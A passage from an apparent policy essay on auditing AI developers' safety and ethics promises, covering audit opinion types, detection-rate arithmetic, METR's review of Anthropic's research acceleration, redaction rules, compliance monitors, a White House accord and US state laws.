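| Qualified | There is a serious problem or gap in the evidence, but it is confined | "Except for the release of March 4, when a manager had closed an objection without opening its evidence, the company released no model while an objection was unanswered." |
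| Adverse | Serious problems run through the whole subject | "In our opinion, the company did not keep its promise. It released 14 of 60 models while an objection was unanswered." |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence, and the gap could affect everything | "We express no opinion. The company did not let us search its message channels, so we do not know which objections staff raised." |

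A company with something to hide would much rather receive a disclaimer than an adverse opinion, and it can try to get a disclaimer by blocking access. The IAASB's rules for financial audits partly guard against this by requiring an auditor who disclaims an opinion to describe any serious problem already found. The auditor should also name whoever caused the gap in evidence, as the wording in the table does.

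A qualified opinion suits accounts better than it suits an absolute promise, because accounts with one wrong figure are still useful. The developer promised to release *no* model while an objection was unanswered, so a single breach breaks that promise, and "qualified" sounds like a near pass. The auditor should therefore state the number of breaches in the opinion's first sentence. It would also help to give a separate opinion on each of the five claims behind the promise. A company that replied to every objection on time but never opened the evidence would then get a clean opinion on timing and an adverse one on reading, and the first could not offset the second.

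Real reviews don't always fit the four forms. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR was persuaded by other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A conduct auditor will sometimes need to write a similar opinion, for example when a manager gave a weak reply to an objection but the auditor later finds test results that prove the model was safe on that point. In that case, the company made the right decision but could not show that it knew the model was safe.

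METR also published two versions of that review, one of the report as METR first received it and one that anticipates Anthropic's corrections. It recommends the first. This is good practice because otherwise a company that fixes its report after seeing a draft review would look as if it had got everything right the first time.

### What an auditor can defend

An auditor could defend the statement "We found no breach in the decisions we tested" in court. It covers a known list of decisions tested against published criteria, and anyone who finds an overlooked breach in one of those decisions can challenge the auditor's work.

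An auditor cannot defend the opinion "The company acts ethically." It has no criteria, and it covers decisions that nobody examined, including future ones. It also requires the auditor to settle disputes over values, such as the one about software flaws and hospitals. And a company could answer every staff objection well while misleading the public about its models.

The defensible sentence can convey almost nothing, because an auditor who read ten tickets and opened none of the attachments could truthfully write it. The auditor should therefore state how many decisions the team tested, how it chose them, and how many of the invented breaches its reviewers caught when it tested them.

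A useful statement between the two is that the company kept its promise throughout 2025 and 2026. This covers all sixty decisions, not only those tested, so the auditor must do enough work to justify reasonable assurance. But it still covers only one promise over two years, and the company's marketing staff may want to claim more. The audit contract should require the company to quote the opinion in full or not at all, so that "no breach in the decisions we tested" doesn't become "independently certified as ethical" in a press release.

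### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer has broken its promise in the way described earlier, with three breaches among sixty releases. If it has, an auditor who examines thirty randomly chosen releases and recognises half the breaches in them has a 58% chance of catching at least one. Suppose also that the auditor wrongly accuses 5% of the companies that kept their promise, perhaps by misreading a technical reply.

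It is easiest to work this out by imagining 1,000 such developers:

- 300 break the promise. The auditor catches 174 of them and gives the other 126 a clean report.
- 700 keep the promise. The auditor wrongly accuses 35 of them and gives the other 665 a clean report.

That makes 791 clean reports, of which 126 went to companies that broke their promise. A clean report therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that a company broke its promise from 30% to about 16% (126/791).

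Now suppose the auditor does a paper audit, checking only that every ticket has a reply, and so catches 10% of the companies that break their promise. The auditor gives clean reports to 270 of the 300, and the reader's estimate falls only to about 29% (270/935). The table also includes the audit of all twenty costly decisions and ten others, on the assumption that all three breaches are among the costly ones.

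| Audit | Chance of catching a company that broke its promise | Reader's estimate after a clean report | Reader's estimate after a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper audit | 10% | 29% | 46% |
| 30 releases at random | 58% | 16% | 83% |
| All costly decisions and 10 others | 88% | 5% | 88% |

On these assumptions, even an adverse report from the paper audit would usually be wrong, because the audit catches so few guilty companies that false alarms outnumber them.

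The reader's starting point also matters. Someone who began at 60% would still be at 40% after a clean report from the audit with a 58% detection rate. Two people can therefore read the same report, make no mistakes, and disagree about whether to trust the company.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured a false alarm rate for conduct audits. But the calculation shows why an auditor should publish an estimated detection rate. A reader who cannot tell whether a clean report came from the paper audit or from the one with 58% detection, and thinks each equally likely, ends up at 23%, and so gets little benefit from the better auditor's work.

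### Letters from management

Before signing an opinion, a financial auditor asks the company's executives for a *management representation letter*, in which they confirm in writing that they have met their responsibilities and disclosed what they know. For the promise about objections, it might include this:

> We have given you every safety objection from 2025 and 2026 that we know of, whatever channel it came through. We don't know of anyone who withdrew an objection under pressure.

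The letter is useful for the same reasons as the signed release form. An executive may check with her managers before she signs it, and she cannot later say that nobody asked her.

But the IAASB tells financial auditors that such letters are not sufficient evidence by themselves. An executive who hid an objection from the auditor will probably sign a letter that denies it. An honest executive may sign without knowing about the objection, like the one who approved the noon release after reading a summary that listed "no open issues". If every company that kept its promise would sign, and 95% of those that broke it would too, a signature lowers the reader's estimate of the chance that the company broke its promise from 30% to 29%. The paper audit lowers it by about as much.

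An executive's refusal to sign a representation letter is more informative than a signature, although an honest company's lawyers might also object to the words "every objection". In a financial audit, the auditor must disclaim an opinion if management will not sign the basic representations. The letter is a better use of a company's word than the rule in Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, because if executives refuse to sign, the auditor keeps all the other evidence and has a new reason for suspicion. Under the Apollo rule, a refusal to attest can keep a witness's account out of the published report.

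The auditor should ask for letters from the managers who handled the objections as well as from the top executives. Each letter, like the release form, should list the objections one by one.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This was a question of fact rather than ethical conduct, but METR had to work out how to publish an opinion when the company controlled most of the evidence, and a conduct auditor will face the same problem.

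According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. At forty hours a week, that staffing comes to roughly 1,100 hours, a little over half of what AstraZeneca's ethics audit took. METR accepted no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

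METR had unusually deep access. Its own list of what it received, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future one. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not try out the unreleased models and worked from records and interviews. Anthropic announced during those same weeks that it had started to give METR employee-like access, but Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received that access for this assessment.

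METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number. METR estimates that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

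METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the team had some internal disagreements and that METR cautioned that the speedup may not extend to "messy" tasks that cannot be graded automatically.

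Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR writes that the redactions removed a majority of the evidence it had found most informative. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing evidence as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

This affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can inspect the index behind the claim that progress has doubled, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 is similar to METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for believing AI caused most of the speedup are redacted, so anyone who accepts the 80% figure is mostly trusting METR's judgement. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the project and has not seen the full report, which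 puts her in nearly the same position as any other reader.

METR was open about its own process, which makes it easier to trust. It disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. Accountants in the United States normally have to step off an audit while they are discussing a job with the client. METR also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

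It also reported that Anthropic had dropped a planned check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check concerned how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. For an audit of conduct, this would have been the most interesting part, since it bears directly on whether safety is "a top priority". Anthropic may have had a good reason for stopping the check, but an auditor would call the result a disclaimer caused by the client, and it should appear beside the main conclusion instead of among the notes on process.

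### The private report and the public one

METR published a second document on the same day, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had issued the report in August and had also given METR a private version. METR could therefore compare what Anthropic told the public with what it had written for itself, which outsiders can almost never do. Anthropic has pledged candour in its Risk Reports, so the comparison amounts to a small audit of that pledge.

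Anthropic's public report described a large speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this to investors on August 14. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

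The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI doing the research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR is more cautious in its review. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

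In Anthropic's defence, its best estimate was below two and it suspected that the true figure was lower still, so the public sentence accurately stated what it believed. The objection is that Anthropic knew it might be over the line and told readers only that it was under. The IAASB would count a serious omission of this kind as a misstatement. Chan and Huamani report that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

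A fair opinion on this pledge would probably be qualified. Anthropic disclosed that its research was speeding up, published a number close to the right one, and gave an outside reviewer the document that revealed the gap. A company trying to deceive the public would have done none of this. But Anthropic left out the uncertainty where its own policy made it matter. Secrecy is a poor excuse, because "close to two, and possibly above it" would have told competitors nothing about how to copy the speedup. The public waited almost twelve weeks for the fuller picture. According to Cotra, Anthropic wrote in a filing for investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is closer to the private version.

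### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

When Anthropic announced its work with evaluators in October, it cited details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information it could not publish. It described the redactions in METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

A UK House of Commons committee covering business, science and trade then asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied by letter on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

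The argument for secrecy is serious. If METR had published how Anthropic speeds up its research, every competitor could have tried the same methods, and the race that worries so many people would have sped up. A security report could similarly give attackers a list of unfixed flaws. And a company that expected to lose its secrets would never let an evaluator in. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if they were necessary to get the report, and this seems right for a first attempt.

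The same information is also worth a great deal of money to Anthropic. A company that cared only about safety and one that cared only about profit would both have redacted the estimates of algorithmic progress, so an outsider can't infer Anthropic's motives from the redaction. The argument for secrecy is also much stronger against telling everyone than against telling one more person. Parliamentary committees can receive evidence in confidence. A leak would be irreversible and few MPs could judge the technical details, but it would be possible to find a reader outside both Anthropic and METR who can keep a secret. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should want to see the full report.

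### Rules for redaction

An auditor and a company could agree on some rules before the work begins, and several of them have already been tried:

- *Leave the conclusion alone.* The company may remove evidence but never the opinion, or the auditor's view of how confident readers should be. METR was able to share its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic freely.
- *List every removal.* After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Lucas Sato, a METR staff member, answered a reader's question by naming the three things that METR had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He added that none of them affected the conclusions. A list like this takes ten minutes to write and tells readers whether they should worry.
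- *Count what was left out as well as what was blacked out.* METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company could get round every other rule here by writing a report with nothing in it to redact.
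- *Give the auditor both versions.* Anthropic did this for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) by sharing redacted and unredacted drafts. The gap over the factor of two came to light because METR had both texts again in 2026.
- *Blur before deleting.* An exact figure can become a range, and a named technique can become "a change to training". Readers lose some precision but can still follow the argument.
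- *State what the published evidence supports without the rest.* The auditor would give two conclusions, one from everything the team saw and one from what readers can see. If they differ a lot, readers know how much they are taking on trust.
- *Let a second outsider read everything.* This person would write one public paragraph on whether the full evidence supports the conclusion. It should be someone who has no hope of being invited back.
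- *Set an end date.* Training methods go out of date quickly, so the company should have to release redacted material after, say, eighteen months, unless an outside referee agrees that it is still dangerous.

Most of these would burden a company very little, and it is hard to think of a good reason to refuse them. Companies will probably resist the second reader and the end date, because both take away some control over real secrets. An auditor who insisted on both in a voluntary audit might lose the job. The auditor could reasonably give up the end date to get the second reader, since confirmation now is worth more to the public than the documents in eighteen months.

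A conduct audit should also need far fewer redactions than METR's assessment did. METR was measuring what competitors most want to know, whereas an auditor of the promise about objections mostly reports who knew what, and when. For example, the auditor might report, "An engineer objected to a release at 4 p.m. Her manager closed the objection at 9 the next morning without opening her results, and the company released the model at noon." Neither a competitor nor an attacker could use that finding. The auditor might have to keep her test results secret until the company had fixed the problem, but could publish the times of the objection, its closure and the release on the day the audit ended.

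## Follow-up, legal duties and penalties

After the auditor publishes the finding about the noon release, the company could promise to "reflect on the lessons" and change nothing. BP had accurate warnings about Texas City two months before the disaster there. A finding is much more likely to lead to change if the audit contract specifies in advance who must respond, by when, who will check, and what the consequences will be if the company does not act.

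A named person should be responsible for responding to each finding. If a finding is addressed to "management", each manager can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. This finding should go to the executive who approves releases, who would reply in writing, saying whether she accepts it and what she will change. She might have sixty days to reply, or a week if customers are already using the model. On the last day, the auditor would publish her reply or report that she hadn't sent one.

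A second audit then has to look at later releases, because a company can answer a finding with a new procedure that works no better, as Facebook did after PwC criticised its checks on phone makers. The results can still mislead if there have been few releases. Suppose the company broke its promise in three of 60 releases and has since made 15 more. If nothing had changed, each new release would have a 5% chance of a breach, and all 15 would be clean 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), so a clean second audit would prove little. If the company had broken its promise in 14 of 60 releases and nothing had changed, all 15 would be clean only 2% of the time. When breaches are rare, the auditor should also check whether their cause has gone, for instance by filing a test objection to see whether it reaches the executive who approves the release.

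Ignoring a finding must also carry a penalty. Gujarat's dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, cut their pollution most. An AI developer could dock an executive's bonus or bar her team from releasing anything new until she has dealt with a finding. Barring releases would probably work better, since a large bonus for launching on time can outweigh a small deduction.

### A monitor with a court behind him

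The strongest existing model is the independent compliance monitor. Governance Authority's glossary entry *Independent Compliance Monitor* defines this as an outside person or firm that assesses whether a company is meeting its obligations, often under a settlement with an enforcement agency. A monitor usually stays for years and reports to someone who can punish the company.

In July 2013 a federal judge in New York, Denise Cote, found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise the price of e-books. She ordered the company to improve its antitrust policies and training, and that October she appointed Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, to monitor the work for two years at Apple's expense.

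Apple objected almost at once to Bromwich's fees and to his requests to interview senior executives and directors, then asked the courts to suspend the monitorship. Cote refused, and so did an appeals court. In Bromwich's position, an evaluator working inside an AI company by invitation could have done little except complain in public or leave. In October 2015 the Justice Department told Cote that Apple now had meaningful antitrust policies and training, and recommended that the monitorship end, despite Apple's difficult relationship with Bromwich.

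A monitor got results from a company that did not want him, but those results were narrower than they sound. The appeals court let Bromwich continue on the understanding that he would assess Apple's policies and training, not investigate whether its employees were breaking antitrust law. Even with the court's backing, his work was closer to a compliance audit than a conduct audit. A monitor checking whether a company keeps its promise about staff objections would need an order that lets him read the objections and the replies.

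Monitors also tend to start work after the harm has occurred. Governance Authority notes that a company can voluntarily hire one before any misconduct, but the company can usually dismiss a monitor it has hired. A developer could partly address this by giving someone else a reason to enforce the arrangement, for example by signing a contract that lets a large customer cancel if the developer leaves a serious finding unanswered.

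### The White House accord

AI developers have recently promised to hire outside auditors, though no court stands behind the promise. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Under the accord, developers of frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

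1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

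The board committee is the most useful part of the accord for follow-up, because an auditor's finding would at least go to a body with a duty to act on it. But there is no penalty for ignoring the finding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced any means of enforcing it. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

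A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up. It has told AI companies to report incidents, with the warning that "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. On December 3 it met the companies (with SpaceX in place of xAI, both led by Elon Musk), and the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets them out:

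| Deadline | What each company agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene independent directors, as a board committee, to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

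The dates make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but their order is odd. The companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards, so an auditor may sign up without knowing the criteria. The board committee might also meet before the auditor has tested anything, because the auditor's work has no deadline. The commitment to a board review is also weaker than the rest, since each company "will aim to have" the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

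Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality, and one might even hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably win business if the rules favoured accredited firms. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), also written by someone in the trade, calls for rules partly to stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both writers have an interest in the outcome, but they describe the same problem, that a developer can hire a cheaper, more lenient firm, and the accord does nothing to prevent it.

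The accord also has little to do with ethical commitments. Its auditors would assess controls on models, such as those meant to stop a model from hacking other systems. An auditor could fully meet the accord's terms without reading any staff objections, unless the company treated the handling of objections as one of its controls.

Supporters see the accord as proof that the industry can govern itself. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that safety and innovation do not conflict, because safety is how companies earn trust. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive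 step" towards a standard for self-regulation, although he thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

The better arguments for a voluntary agreement are speed and flexibility. Six rivals agreed to hire auditors by the end of 2026, while the first state law to require an audit will not do so until 2028. A short agreement is also easier to revise than a statute. Duball reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI.

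Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, which seems fair. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the harm. But a moral obligation can have some force if outsiders can tell who has broken it. In January, journalists could ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, what the auditor may examine, and whether the auditor has sold the company anything else. If a company won't answer, its auditor is probably not very independent.

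### What the laws make an auditor check

Three states have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and all three place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California and Illinois define a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

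California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, describes the approach as letting companies design and disclose their own practices while government bodies verify their claims. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether a developer is following its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar framework requirements.

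Neither law requires an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) notes. Advocates pushed for one in both states, but the provision did not survive, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must know about frontier model safety and, according to Cooley, be free of certain conflicts of interest. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary, and send the report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

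This gives findings a publication deadline, a powerful reader and a second audit a year later. However, Levi and colleagues do not mention any duty to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The fines are also small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day, which is more than the largest fine for a first violation. Only the attorney general can sue, not employees or customers. Most developers will probably worry more about the published report than about these penalties.

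The auditor in Illinois checks compliance with the law, which requires a developer to follow its published framework. The auditor therefore has to consider a commitment such as "No model is released while a safety objection from staff is unanswered" if it is in the framework, but not if it appears only in a blog post. The Illinois General Assembly's bill defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risks, which could easily include a procedure for handling objections to a dangerous model.

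Congress has only proposals so far. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would require the largest companies to submit their models to independent audits, and OpenAI supports parts of it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, describes two other proposals that would give the government a more direct role. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

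| Law or proposal | Who checks | What they check | Would they check the promise about objections? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State authorities, with no required auditor | The law's rules, including compliance with the developer's framework | Only if it is in the framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | State authorities, with no required auditor | The law's rules, including those on frameworks | Only if it is in the framework |
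| Illinois's law | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | The law's rules, compliance with the framework, and the controls behind both | Only if it is in the framework |
| FRONTIER Act | An independent auditor | Mainly models and their safety | Probably not |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | Whether a model is fit for release | Probably not |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Mainly the risks from models | Perhaps, if they notice a breach |

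None of these measures clearly requires anyone to audit conduct beyond the law and the framework. A modest amendment would help by having the auditor list every safety promise the developer has made in public and report on those specific enough to test.

### When a broken promise becomes a deception

A promise that no framework covers can still have legal force, because companies may not deceive the people who buy their products or shares. The FTC calls a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that would affect their choices.

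Suppose a hospital chooses a developer's model partly because of the promise about objections, but the developer has been closing objections unread for a year. The FTC would have a reasonable case because the promise was specific, the hospital understood it in the ordinary way, and it affected the purchase. The case would be weaker if the buyers were students who wanted help with essays and had never heard of the promise. Because a broken promise is not automatically a lie, the case would also be weaker if the company had sincerely meant to keep the promise and failed once.

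In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). A subpoena is not an accusation, and the inquiry may end without a case. If it ends in a settlement, the FTC could order a company to keep its promises and let an outsider check that it does. Breaking an FTC order is much more expensive than breaking a promise, as Facebook found when it was penalized $5 billion for violating an earlier order.

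How far the FTC goes also depends on politics. Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, but not the FTC.

Investors have a similar protection, which matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. A company may not mislead them about anything important to the value of its shares, and the SEC used this rule against Facebook. But courts are wary of treating a code of ethics as a statement of fact. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found he had broken its standards of conduct. Shareholders sued, arguing that the company had misled them by promoting those standards. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled against the shareholders, because such a code expresses aspirations and does not guarantee that everyone will live up to them.

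A conduct audit could make cases like these easier to prove, since it shows who knew what, and when. The chief executive might honestly believe before the audit that managers answer every objection, but once she has read an adverse opinion, she can no longer leave that promise on the company's website and claim she thought it was true. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. If many follow that advice by sending drafts through their lawyers, auditors will find it harder to publish what they learn.

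### Will companies promise less?

A lawyer who has read the Hewlett-Packard case might tell a developer to delete its promise about objections and write "We value the views of our staff" instead. The developer would lose little, because few customers would notice, and it would remove the risk of a lawsuit. Audits make vague wording more tempting, because an auditor can only find that a developer broke a promise if the promise is specific.

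Companies already show signs of retreat, though these don't prove that they fear enforcement. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its evaluations after missing a deadline, and OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration. Either company could reply that it was correcting a badly written rule or being honest about a goal it may not reach.

If penalties lead a developer to withdraw a promise to answer objections that it never meant to keep, the public is better informed. It would be more worrying if a developer that kept its promise in 57 of 60 releases withdrew it because of the three lapses, since its engineers would lose a written rule they could point to when a manager ignored them. Penalties should therefore fall mostly on companies that hide or repeat a breach. A developer that finds its own lapse, reports it within a month and fixes the cause could receive only a public notice.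 This would also give managers less reason to keep bad news from the auditor.

Illinois requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, which helps prevent companies from quietly weakening their commitments. Auditors could do the same for promises outside the framework by printing the old and new wording side by side, with the company's reason for the change. A company could give a false reason, but its staff would know, and some of them would say so.

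Government departments, hospital groups and other large buyers could also refuse to buy from any developer that has not made a testable promise about staff objections, and could write that promise into the contract to make it enforceable. This would work well for developers that depend on large customers, but would have little effect on those that earn their money from individual subscribers.

The best general remedy is probably for the law to specify the subjects on which a developer must make a statement, and let the developer decide what to say. British listed companies are under a similar rule, which requires them to follow a code of corporate governance or explain why they have not. An AI developer would have to state what happens when an employee objects to a release. It could answer "nothing", but that answer would be published. If it gave a vague answer such as "We take all concerns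 seriously", the auditor would print those words with the note "too vague to test", beside a competitor's promise and the number of releases in which the competitor had kept it.
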